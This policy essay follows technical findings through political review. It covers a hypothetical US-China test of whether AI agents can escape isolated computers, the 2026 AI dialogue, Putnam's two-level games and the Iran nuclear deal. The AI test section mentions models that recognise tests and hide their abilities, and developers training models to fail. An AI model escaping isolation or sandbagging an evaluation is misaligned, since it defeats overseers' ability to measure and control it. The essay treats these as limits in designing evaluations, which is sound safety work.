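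Experts can be reluctant to add even simple reservations. In a 1998 letter to Physics Today, an American member of an earlier working group, in 1959, recalled proposing a clause that the assessment was "based on existing knowledge", which he considered uncontroversial. He also recalled asking the State Department for instructions on a point about radar. Officials in Washington asked what an ionospheric radar was, then referred him to a presidential adviser who was in Geneva on his own team. The delegation ended up writing its own instructions.

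Finally, the experts should keep the question of what a system can detect separate from whether that is enough. Fisk's suggestion to describe all three plans would have done this. But leaders may ignore a list of options, while a single recommendation gives them something to act on. Eisenhower's quick offer of talks suggests that Fedorov was politically shrewd to insist on one plan. Still, a recommendation from scientists who don't know what risk their government will accept is likely to fail once someone in that government asks whether the system detects enough.

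### A joint finding about an AI model test

Suppose American and Chinese engineers have developed a test of whether an AI agent can break out of the isolated computers where its developers run it. They make 100 variants of one older open-weight model. They train 40 to have the skills needed to escape and leave the other 60 without them. Both teams then run the test on all 100 without knowing which are which. The test flags 36 of the 40 dangerous variants and 3 of the 60 harmless ones.

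The engineers might be tempted to announce a "workable and effective" test for dangerous agents. This would repeat the mistake of 1958. They could write this instead:

1. **Result.** The test flagged 36 of 40 variants that could escape and 3 of 60 that could not. All were variants of one model.
2. **Uncertainty.** For further variants of this model, we expect the test to flag between 77 and 96 per cent of the dangerous ones, and between 2 and 14 per cent of the harmless ones. We do not know how well it works on other models.
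3. **Evasion.** We did not study models that recognise a test and hide their abilities, or developers who train a model to fail.
4. **What would change this finding.** We will revise it if the test gives results outside these ranges on a second model, if a model that passed later escapes, or if somebody shows a reliable way to hide the ability.
5. **Revision.** A team that obtains such a result will send its data to the other team within 30 days. Both will repeat the test within 90 days and publish either a new joint estimate or separate estimates with reasons. Until then they will mark the affected figures as disputed.
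6. **Decisions for governments.** We make no recommendation on how many dangerous models a country can accept missing, or on what a company should do when a model is flagged.

The Chinese and English versions should use the same worked example, with the same settings and expected scores, so that the two teams do not unknowingly build different tests.

Officials can use the second clause to estimate how much work they may be taking on. If companies submit 400 models a year and nearly all are harmless, the test will wrongly flag between 8 and 56. Each would need a closer examination, much as a suspicious earthquake needed a visit. If the first experiment on a new kind of model raises the false alarm rate to 40 per cent, there will be 160. A government that has promised to examine every flagged model will then look for a way out, or accuse the other side of inventing the problem. It would be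 safer to promise a fixed number of examinations and let the engineers advise on which models to choose.

Clause 3 covers the AI equivalent of testing a bomb in a big hole, and could raise the same problem of secrecy. An engineer who discovers how to make a dangerous model pass the test may not want to publish the method, but she can still tell the other team how much it weakens the test. If the method reduces the share of dangerous variants caught from 90 per cent to 10, both governments need to know that figure, even if only one of them knows the method. Understating the effect, as the Berkner panel did, would leave the other side relying on a test that its partner no longer trusts.

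A government could abuse the fourth clause by producing one doubtful result after another to avoid acting on the finding. The obligation to hand over data limits this, because the other team can check whether each result is real. But the team cannot check a result from an unreleased model that its owner will not share. In that case the engineers should try to reproduce the effect on a model that both sides can run. If they cannot reproduce it, they should record the claim beside the finding and leave the joint figures unchanged.

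## Taking a technical conclusion through political review

Suppose the American engineers return with the joint finding sketched above, about a test for whether AI agents can escape, and want to give their Chinese colleagues the full written procedure and repeat the experiment on a second model. Several offices in Washington have to approve the sharing, and some can block it alone, but none has to approve the figures. The Chinese engineers face a similar process, most of which outsiders cannot see.

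### The route through Washington

The engineers should have asked for their first permission before the talks began. Under the State Department's Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 circular, an agency needs the department's authority to negotiate or sign a binding international agreement. The agency submits a draft text, a cost estimate, and a legal memorandum identifying the statute or constitutional power it relies on. CAISI could avoid the formal request by writing a nonbinding text. Lawyers would still check the wording, since "the parties shall" suggests an obligation and "the participants intend to" does not.

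Other agencies then comment, and a finished joint text is harder to clear than a presentation. The engineers can delete a slide if an intelligence officer objects to it, but to change a paragraph of a joint procedure they have to go back to the Chinese team, whose own ministries may already have approved the old version.

Disputes that the agencies can't settle go to the White House, normally through National Security Council staff. In 2026 the heads of the two departments that matter most disagree about China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as favouring chip sales to China and Bessent as more hawkish, and adds that Trump has acknowledged both views. Because CAISI's engineers work for Lutnick and Bessent leads the talks, the engineers' finding needs the support of both men, or a president willing to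 choose between them.

Congress usually hears about an agreement after officials have signed it. Under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, the State Department must send Congress the text of international agreements that are not treaties. For fifty years officials could avoid this requirement by keeping a text non-binding. Since September 2023 the department has also had to report non-binding texts that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, and any others that the chair or senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations or House Foreign Affairs Committee raises in writing. The Act does not give Congress a veto. It also exempts non-binding texts that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies make under their own authority, so a standard for testing military AI could take effect without a report under the Act.

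It is unclear whether the September 2026 understanding on AI falls under the Act. The two governments issued matching announcements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, but neither has published a signed text. Lawyers could argue that the announcements are not an instrument. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, could raise the question by sending the State Department a written request for the text.

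A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the U.S. senators present, which the nuclear test ban failed to get in 1999. A shared test procedure would not need to be a treaty. But American law requires a treaty or new legislation before the government can commit to limiting its armaments in a militarily significant way, and a promise to keep certain autonomous weapons out of service might count as such a limit. Presidents prefer non-binding texts because they are quick to conclude, but the next president can drop them just as quickly.

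Even a text that never goes before Congress may need legislation to work. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Bessent can promise to warn Beijing, but he can't pass on incidents that companies haven't reported to him. Congress would have to create that reporting duty unless an existing statute lets an agency impose it.

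### Spending bans

Congress can also refuse to pay for contact with a rival. In April 2011 Frank Wolf, the Virginia Republican whose subcommittee funded NASA, added the Wolf Amendment to a spending law, and Congress has kept renewing it. It bars NASA from using its money to plan or carry out any bilateral programme with China or a Chinese-owned company unless a later law specifically allows it. The ban also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which matters more for AI because that office helps write the president's AI policy.

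The White House office challenged the ban within weeks. Its director, John Holdren, met Chinese officials in Washington in May 2011, on the grounds that Congress could not use its spending power to stop the president's diplomacy. The Justice Department endorsed that view in September. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. Civil servants invited to similar meetings today therefore have two contradictory official opinions to go by.

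The ban allows contact if NASA certifies to Congress in advance that the contact carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no official whom the US government links to human rights abuses. NASA used this procedure to talk to Chinese counterparts about observing the landing of a Chinese probe on the far side of the Moon in January 2019. In 2021 the two space agencies also exchanged data on the orbits of their spacecraft around Mars, to avoid a collision. In both cases, the engineers could say exactly what data they would share and why.

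Supporters of the ban stress that China's space programme has close military ties. Critics reply that China has built its own space station anyway. We can't tell from either fact how much technology the ban has protected, and after fifteen years there is still no good estimate.

Congress could easily write an AI version of the Wolf Amendment, because the yearly bill that carries the amendment also funds the Commerce Department, including CAISI. Sponsors could add a sentence ending CAISI's part in the dialogue to a bill that the president has to sign to keep agencies open. If they copied Wolf's wording, CAISI's engineers could still meet Chinese colleagues in groups with other countries, since the ban applies only to bilateral work. Some members of Congress are already watching this kind of contact. In May 2026 John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on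 China, released a report on NASA's compliance with research security rules.

### The route through Beijing

Under Chinese law, the foreign ministry manages international agreements and reviews drafts from other ministries. A ministry can sign an agreement in its own name on matters within its remit, but important matters go to the State Council, and the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies the most important treaties.

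The procedure leaves open which ministry would lead on an AI test. The foreign ministry has a Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who spoke in that role at a UN meeting in Xi'an in August 2026, according to *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo* (2026). The commerce ministry speaks for the trade consultations in which the first session took place. The Cyberspace Administration regulates models and conducts security assessments of "important data" exports. American engineers might therefore work with it on a test before it decides what a Chinese laboratory may send them. The other ministries that joined the Geneva talks in 2024 would expect to comment.

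In China, Communist Party commissions coordinate the ministries. The most relevant commissions are those for foreign affairs, for cyberspace, and for science and technology. The Cyberspace Administration also serves as the cyberspace commission's office. A question about weapons would also go to the Central Military Commission. If these bodies can't agree, or if the matter is important enough, the Politburo Standing Committee or Xi Jinping decides.

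Outsiders see very little of this process. The commissions publish short accounts of some of their meetings but do not report who objected to what. The best evidence that the ministries matter is from *Policy Making in China* (1988), in which Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg showed that Chinese ministries bargained at length over energy projects and could stall one another's plans. If the same is true of AI, a Chinese refusal may come from a single office whose objection could be met with a small change, though a foreign engineer would rarely learn which office it was.

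The nuclear test ban treaty is a discouraging example. China signed it in 1996 but has never ratified it, and Chinese officials said for years that the legislature was considering it. Many foreign analysts think China's leaders are waiting for the United States to ratify first. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from the official explanation.

The 2026 dialogue has an advantage because the leaders endorsed it before the experts had concluded anything. Global Times reported that in Shenzhen Xi called for concrete action to implement what the two presidents had agreed. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the newspaper that working teams should now put those understandings into practice. Chinese ministries will hesitate to obstruct a dialogue that Xi supports. But Xi has endorsed the principle of human control of AI, and a ministry could still object to any part of a test procedure.

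### Why a deal that both teams like can fail

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the American political scientist Robert Putnam, describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each has to win approval from people at home, such as legislators, ministries or interest groups. Putnam calls all the deals those people would approve the country's "win-set". An agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

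For example, suppose a scale measures how much a team shares about its test, from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything). At level 3, the team shares the written procedure, which the other side needs to run the test. Level 4 adds the scoring rules, and level 5 adds a few old sample questions. Above 7, both teams fear giving away dangerous knowledge. So both accept anything from 3 to 7, and they settle on 5.

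In one capital, however, an office that must approve the deal will accept at most 4. The deal fails, although the engineers would have accepted 4 and the capital would have approved it. If a new accusation of distillation lowers the limit to 2, no level can satisfy both the engineers and the capital, so better drafting can't save the deal.

| Highest level the capital will approve | Levels that everyone accepts | What happens to the deal at 5 |
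|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 to 6 | It passes |
| 4 | 3 to 4 | It fails, but a deal at 4 would have passed |
| 2 | None | It fails, and so would any other deal |

If the limit is 4, telling the engineers earlier would have been enough. If it is 2, either politicians have to raise it or the engineers have to design a weaker form of cooperation, such as running separate tests and comparing only the verdicts.

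Engineers seldom know the limit exactly. Suppose they think their government has a 40 per cent chance of accepting 5 and is certain to accept 4. If a deal at 5 is worth 10 points to them and a deal at 4 is worth 8, proposing 5 earns them 4 points on average, while proposing 4 earns them 8. They should propose 5 only if they are more than 80 per cent sure that it will pass. This assumes that a rejection is final. If they can come back with 4, they lose only time and some of the other team's patience.

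Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which a negotiator cannot keep a commitment because people at home reject it. The other side may not be able to tell which has happened. A Chinese engineer who hears that Washington has rejected level 5 may reasonably wonder whether the Americans ever meant it.

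A narrow limit can also help a negotiator. An American who can prove that Washington will accept no more than 4 may persuade the Chinese team to settle for 4, even if the team preferred 6. Putnam thought that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship have more trouble using this argument, because others doubt that their leaders face much resistance. Chinese delegates can say that a ministry objects, but the Americans can't check. American limits are easier to believe because members of Congress publish their letters.

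Foreign pressure can help change minds at home. One of Putnam's main cases is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise to the world level. In each government, some officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped them win the argument. American officials who want companies to report AI incidents could likewise use the alert channel with China to help make their case.

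### The Science and Technology Agreement

The review of the US-China Science and Technology Agreement shows these pressures. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the agreement in January 1979, weeks after the two countries opened diplomatic relations. It provides no funding but sets the terms for joint research between the two countries' government agencies, such as who owns an invention. It originally covered agriculture, energy, space, health, the environment, earth sciences and engineering, among other fields, and more could be added. Perhaps the best-known joint project of that period was a study of about a quarter of a million Chinese women, which showed that folic acid prevents severe birth defects.

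The two governments usually renewed the agreement every five years, and it was due to expire in August 2023. That June, Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and nine other Republicans asked Secretary of State Antony Blinken to let it lapse. They argued that China would use joint research to strengthen its military. Their most vivid example was a 2018 project in which American and Chinese weather agencies launched instrument balloons to study the atmosphere. The United States had shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon four months before the letter.

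The example was weaker than it sounded, because weather balloons are an old and widely available technology and the letter did not show that the project had taught China anything useful for spying. The general worry was more reasonable. In response, more than a thousand academics signed a letter, organised by the Stanford physicists Steven Kivelson and Peter Michelson, arguing that ending the agreement would damage American research too.

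President Biden's administration took neither side's advice in full. It extended the agreement twice, for six months each time, while it negotiated new terms. The second extension expired in August 2024 without a deal. On 13 December 2024, five weeks before Biden left office, the two governments signed a five-year renewal backdated to August. Republican lawmakers had asked the administration to leave the decision to Trump.

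The new version is much narrower, covering only basic research between government agencies. The State Department said the agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. The Americans also obtained stronger terms on researchers' safety and equal access to data. In Putnam's terms, critics in Congress had shrunk the American win-set, and Beijing accepted less rather than lose the agreement. The critics may have strengthened the American negotiators' position, although nobody has published the Chinese side's reasons for agreeing.

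CAISI therefore can't use the agreement as a framework for joint AI research with a Chinese government laboratory. That would need a separate arrangement with its own legal basis and review. The two governments can still talk about AI, as they did in 2026, because talks are not joint research under the agreement. Universities and companies can also work together within export control law.

The reviewers cut AI as a subject, without separating research that makes models more powerful from research that makes them safer. That is partly reasonable, because many safety methods also make models more powerful. But a month earlier the same administration had agreed with Beijing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Engineers who want approval for safety work will have to explain why it belongs with the nuclear statement and not with the technologies the renewal excluded.

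### The politics of the 2026 dialogue

Trump has given reviewers contradictory signals. On 26 September, a day after his summit with Xi ended, he compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" and said of China that he "would rather not integrate", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that Xi called there the same day for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", which KJZZ called a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help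 China.

These positions can be consistent, since a president can reject rules written by many governments and still want an arrangement between two. Trump stressed that the guardrails were for "the two of us", but he didn't say what they would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them. An official deciding whether to clear a test procedure could cite the September remark to block it or the November one to approve it.

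Most of the public pressure for a deeper dialogue has come from Democrats. On 18 September Meeks and 28 House colleagues wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their requests: shared standards and red lines, a standing crisis channel, action to keep advanced AI from spreading to third parties, and contact between researchers. Five days later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators asked Trump for a formal agreement with Xi, with "technological verification" of its terms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

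In October Cantwell proposed a secure channel to Beijing modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The Indian news agency IANS reported that it would handle emergencies such as a major malfunction or loss of control over an autonomous system. Her six-point plan, which was not legislation, also included mandatory federal safety standards, independent audits before release, and export controls coordinated with allies to keep the most advanced American technology from adversaries. The presidents had already agreed to create a channel, so her main addition was the domestic testing and reporting requirements, which would give American officials reliable information to pass on.

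After Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said the AI dialogue with China should continue in the next Congress. Robles and DiMolfetta (2026) quote him in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* as saying that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do". This is a good argument for members who distrust Beijing, because it relies on China's self-interest rather than its goodwill.

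The House China committee sees the relationship mainly as a contest. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, released the results of an investigation into American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China in its title of trying to get these companies "addicted". The investigation began in April and also covered distillation, so the release was not necessarily a response to the summit. Still, a CAISI engineer who proposed an experiment on a Chinese open-weight model would have to explain it to people who had just read that report.

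*Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation published before the September summit, urged officials to be sceptical of any guardrails that nobody can enforce or verify. Cantwell's letter, from the other side of the argument, also asked for verification. A promise to limit AI that neither country could check would therefore have few defenders in Washington. An exchange of test methods has a better chance, because it is useful even if China breaks every other promise. McGuire, the former Biden official, told VOA that the modest results of September might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

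The strongest objection in Beijing is to slowing down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in an essay on 12 September. He wrote that pacing AI would require cooperation with China, but he also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that a foreign ministry spokesman replied by condemning confrontation and "vicious competition". Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

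China's minister of state security joined the diplomats and newspapers in objecting that weekend, with an article in a journal that belongs to the Cyberspace Administration. He wrote that some countries use talk of national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, which was summarising The Washington Post. He has also called for China to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks, so he was not dismissing the dangers. But the article shows that suspicion of American motives reaches the security services, and it appeared in the journal of the regulator that American engineers would most like to work with.

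Chinese suspicion is understandable when Amodei's essay proposes both a joint slowdown and a permanent American lead. But Beijing might not accept a slowdown even if Washington lifted the chip controls. In July, before Amodei's essay, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (Hajdari, 2026) found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. Trump rejects a slowdown too. For now, a slowdown lies outside both governments' win-sets, however strong the technical case for it.

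### How strong should review be?

The best argument for strict political review is that engineers are not accountable to the people who bear the risk. If a shared test procedure helps somebody build a weapon, voters can punish a senator or a president but not the staff of CAISI. Experts can also exceed their mandate without noticing, as the Geneva scientists came close to doing in 1958 when they called their system "workable and effective".

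Reviewers may also know from secret intelligence what a seemingly harmless detail would reveal. But legislators and the public can't check a review that relies on classified information, so an official could block a useful exchange for a bad reason and cite evidence that nobody else may read.

Strict review has other drawbacks. Most reviewers know less about models than the engineers do, and they may judge a conclusion by an unrelated dispute. The most serious danger is that scientists will anticipate the review and write down only what they expect to pass. If Chinese engineers think their ministry will reject a test that flags a Chinese model, they may choose an easier one, and the Americans will receive a joint finding that looks sound but isn't.

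The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a compromise. Scientists write its long reports, and governments accept them without editing each line. Governments then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures from the summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some feared would affect the climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, where anyone could still see them.

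Review of an AI finding could follow the same division. Politicians should decide what their side shares, what it promises and whether it acts on a result, but they should not alter the estimate that a test catches 36 of 40 dangerous variants. The division is imperfect because choosing what to test is partly a political decision, and so is publishing a number that embarrasses a company. A government may have good reason to delay publication, but it should tell the other team about the delay so that nobody mistakes an incomplete finding for a complete one.

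### Preparing for review

Engineers and their managers can do much of the work of review before they have anything to submit:

- Ask for the limit in writing before the talks start. "How much detail about this test may we share?" will get a more useful answer than a request to approve cooperation in general.
- Consult the people who can block the result while the text can still change. In Washington that means the export control lawyers, the intelligence reviewers, and the staff of the foreign affairs and spending committees, from both parties. Gallagher's balloon example would have done less damage if officials had already explained the project to his staff.
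- Draft fallback versions. A team that wants level 5 should also have a text at 4 and know whether 3 would still be worth having. The other team should know that these versions exist, so that it doesn't mistake a retreat for a trick.
- Decide early whether the text is binding, and write it on the assumption that Congress will read it. Officials who choose a non-binding text only to avoid scrutiny may find that one letter from a committee's senior member brings it to Congress anyway.
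- Describe the most harmful thing a hostile reader could do with the material, and explain why the exchange is still worthwhile. Reviewers will ask this question, and a blank answer worries them more than a modest risk.
- Find an agency at home that wants the result. A test that CAISI would use on American models whether or not China joined is much easier to defend than one that exists only for the dialogue.
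- Ask the Chinese team which offices have to agree, and offer to answer their questions directly. The team may not be able to say, but an invitation to the Cyberspace Administration or the foreign ministry's AI coordinator costs little.
- Agree on what the teams will tell each other if a capital misses its date for replying. "Our government has not decided" is an awkward sentence, but it is better than silence.
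- Announce nothing until both reviews are complete. A leader who has praised a text in public will find it harder to accept the small changes that might have saved it.

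## Technical agreements that leaders later set aside

An agreement that survives political review can still end later. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran passed every review that American law required, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it less than three years later. Leaders have also dropped technical work more quietly. American, Russian and international experts worked out how to check material from warheads without revealing the warheads' design, but nobody ever used the method. A spy scandal stopped exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in 1999, although American and Russian laboratories worked together for more than twenty years.

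### The physicists and the Iran deal

By early 2015 Iran and six powers, led by the United States, were deadlocked over how much uranium Iran could enrich. Iran wanted to keep a peaceful enrichment programme, while President Barack Obama wanted its "breakout time", the time it would need "in a full sprint" to make the material for one bomb, to be at least a year, according to Harvard Gazette's *Faith still strong in Iran nuclear deal* (2016).

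Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told an Iranian newspaper that Iranian leaders had pressed him to join the talks, and that he had agreed on condition that the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, came too. The interview was translated by MEMRI, an American group that monitors Middle Eastern media. Both men had ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Moniz as a professor and Salehi as a former doctoral student. Salehi had a reason to exaggerate his part, because Iranian officials were competing for credit at the time. But a senior American official said that Moniz's presence had "not accidentally coincided" with Salehi's, in Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks*. Specialists from the US Energy Department had been on the American team from the beginning.

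Their first group meeting stalled over secrecy. An American expert rejected the assumptions behind Iran's calculations but would not share the American ones because they would reveal how the Americans worked. Salehi then asked Moniz if he had full authority to decide, and Moniz said yes. Salehi challenged him to name one place in the world that enriched uranium in the way Washington was demanding. Moniz left to speak to Obama, then met Salehi alone for two or three hours, and they started again. Salehi thought ordinary experts could not have done this because they "never manage to make a final decision".

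Under the nuclear agreement that Moniz (2015) described in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee*, Iran would cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from almost 12,000 kilograms to 300 and hold it there for fifteen years. It would keep just over 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium. Its breakout time would rise from two or three months to at least a year and stay there for at least ten years.

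A rough calculation gives the one-year estimate. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making 28 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, about enough for one bomb, takes some 5,400 units starting from natural uranium. Each of Iran's oldest centrifuges, the only type the deal allowed to operate for the first ten years, does about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550 a year and would take 14 months. Starting with the permitted 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium saves about 900 units, which cuts the time to a year. Before the deal, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium to need only about 1,100 more units. The 10,000 or so machines then running could have done that in six or seven weeks, plus the time to reconnect them. The limit on the stockpile therefore mattered as much as the limit on centrifuges.

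### Review, inspection and withdrawal

The *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, passed that May, gave Congress a say in the deal. The president had to send Congress the text and wait before lifting any sanctions that Congress had imposed. The wait was normally 30 days but 60 if the text arrived in summer, apparently to allow for the August recess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran*. The State Department also had to assess whether it could catch violations if Iran used every method of concealment the deal did not forbid, which is a sensible test for any agreement with a closed state.

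Congress could stop the sanctions relief in the Iran nuclear deal only by passing a resolution of disapproval, which Obama could veto. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance such a resolution, two short of the 60 needed. The deal took effect although most of the Senate opposed it.

The Act also required the president to decide every 90 days whether he could certify that Iran was complying and that suspending sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate". The same certificate therefore covered both compliance, which inspectors could assess, and a political judgment about sanctions. Donald Trump certified the deal twice in 2017. In October he refused, saying the sanctions relief was disproportionate, and he did not have to show that Iran had broken a limit. Congress could then have restored sanctions through a fast procedure but did not.

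According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), its head, Yukiya Amano, told its board in March 2018 that Iran was carrying out its commitments and that inspectors had visited every site they needed to. Trump announced the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal on 8 May. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), he objected that the deal's limits would expire, that it did not cover missiles or Iran's armed allies abroad, and that inspectors lacked an unqualified right to enter military sites. He also cited documents that Israel had taken from an Iranian archive as "definitive proof" that Iran had lied about its intentions. *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (UN News, 2018) noted that he did not claim Iran had violated the deal. On 9 May, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement* (2018)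 again confirmed that Iran was meeting its commitments.

The technical finding held for as long as anyone could test it. Soon after the withdrawal, Iran had 123.9 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, well below the limit, and no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges installed at Natanz, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Confirms Iran’s Compliance with the JCPOA*. Iran began to exceed the main limits in the middle of 2019, and by early 2023 a Pentagon official put the breakout time at about twelve days. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *Failure of US-Iran talks was all too predictable*, Iran had removed the deal's monitoring equipment by 2022, and returning to the old terms would have required it to give up new abilities for no new benefit.

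The critics had better arguments about what the finding left out. The Israeli documents mostly concerned weapons work from before 2004, which the IAEA had already described in outline, but they helped point inspectors to places where Iran had not declared nuclear material. Inspectors found traces of uranium at some of them. Moniz had conceded in 2016 that the length of the limits was the one criticism worth discussing. In *Iran Nuclear Archive*, published after the withdrawal, he and his former deputy called for verification "that does not sunset", which brought them closer to Trump's complaint. Trump made a political judgement that a one-year breakout time, lasting ten years, was not worth the concessions, and this did not overrule the technical calculation.

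Trump may also have judged the consequences of leaving the Iran nuclear deal better than Moniz did. In 2016 Moniz warned that if Americans walked away they would "walk away alone", because sanctions worked only when many countries applied them. The other governments stayed in the deal, but large European companies left Iran anyway for fear of losing access to American banks and customers, and the sanctions hurt Iran badly. The sanctions did not produce the better deal that Trump had predicted.

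### The expert talks of 2025 and 2026

The United States and Iran began new indirect talks through Oman in April 2025, and technical teams joined that month. Michael Anton, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the American team, though he was not a nuclear specialist. Negotiators had held five rounds when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the sixth was due. American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. In *Key JCPOA Negotiator Talks Prospects for New Deal* (Chaffee 2025), Moniz said that the strikes "did not eliminate" a weapons programme if Iran chose to have one, and that a new deal would have to give great confidence that nothing was hidden. The strikes made such confidence harder to get, because Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites.

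A second attempt in February 2026 had three rounds, again mediated by Oman. After the last round, on 26 February, Oman's foreign minister said that a deal was "within our reach". Oman and Iran announced that technical teams would meet in Vienna the following Monday, according to the news blog *US-Iran talks live* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran on Saturday and killed its supreme leader, so the teams never met.

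Trump and American officials gave different reasons. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump accused Iran of trying to rebuild its nuclear programme but gave no evidence, and that IAEA director Rafael Grossi saw no "structured program" to make weapons. American officials said Iran had not been serious because it had refused an offer of free nuclear fuel and would not discuss its missiles. According to an official familiar with the talks, Iran had offered to pause enrichment, then resume it only on the scale its reactors needed, without stockpiling enriched gas.

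That last condition would have addressed what mattered most in the breakout calculation before 2015, but it is unclear whether the American negotiators saw this. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that the chief negotiator, Steve Witkoff, misunderstood Iran's programme and positions, and that his errors probably shaped Trump's belief that the talks were failing. The association favours arms control agreements and had recordings or transcripts of Witkoff's briefings, but it had not seen the Iranian proposal itself. Better physicists would have helped Trump judge the offer but might not have prevented the war, because Israel's prime minister was demanding limits on missiles and an end to all enrichment, which no change in centrifuge numbers could provide.

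Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum on 17 June that promised an end to the fighting and a final nuclear deal within 60 days. It already settled that Iran would at least dilute its highly enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Negotiators then met in Switzerland and set up four working groups, which Iran's deputy foreign minister said would cover sanctions, nuclear affairs, reconstruction, and monitoring (Naharnet, *Iran says technical talks with US in Switzerland have concluded*, 2026).

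*Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the two sides gave different accounts of their discussions in Switzerland. Vice President JD Vance spoke of good progress on nuclear issues. Iran's spokesman said there had been "no discussion of details", and a deputy foreign minister ruled out early access to the bombed sites. The ceasefire broke down two weeks after the peace announcement. Another round of talks still took place in Doha, but the Iranian spokesman suggested that it did not focus on nuclear issues either. There were no talks by late summer, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

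Mediators resumed their work in September, when Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026) described new hopes for a deal. In October the two sides still disagreed about what should come first. *Qatari mediators return to Tehran to push for US-Iran deal, official says* (2026) reported that Washington wanted to discuss nuclear issues from the start, while Tehran wanted the American blockade of its ports and the oil sanctions lifted first. On 15 November Iran's spokesman said nobody was discussing nuclear details, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). Iranian officials have also refused to send enriched uranium abroad.

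The Sputnik report mentions a proposal by Qatar and Pakistan to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent, the same limit as in the 2015 agreement. Physicists worked out that figure, and mediators can still use it after the end of the agreement and two wars without repeating the work. But they cannot rely on what was known then about Iran's uranium. Before the February war, Iran was thought to hold about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, probably intact but buried, and inspectors had not been able to check.

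### A way to verify warheads that nobody used

In September 1996 the American energy secretary, the Russian atomic energy minister and the head of the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative. Both countries had more plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads than they needed, and they wanted the agency to confirm that this material would not go back into weapons. But the shape and exact mass of a warhead's plutonium core are secret. Neither government may help countries without nuclear weapons to build them, and some of the agency's inspectors come from such countries.

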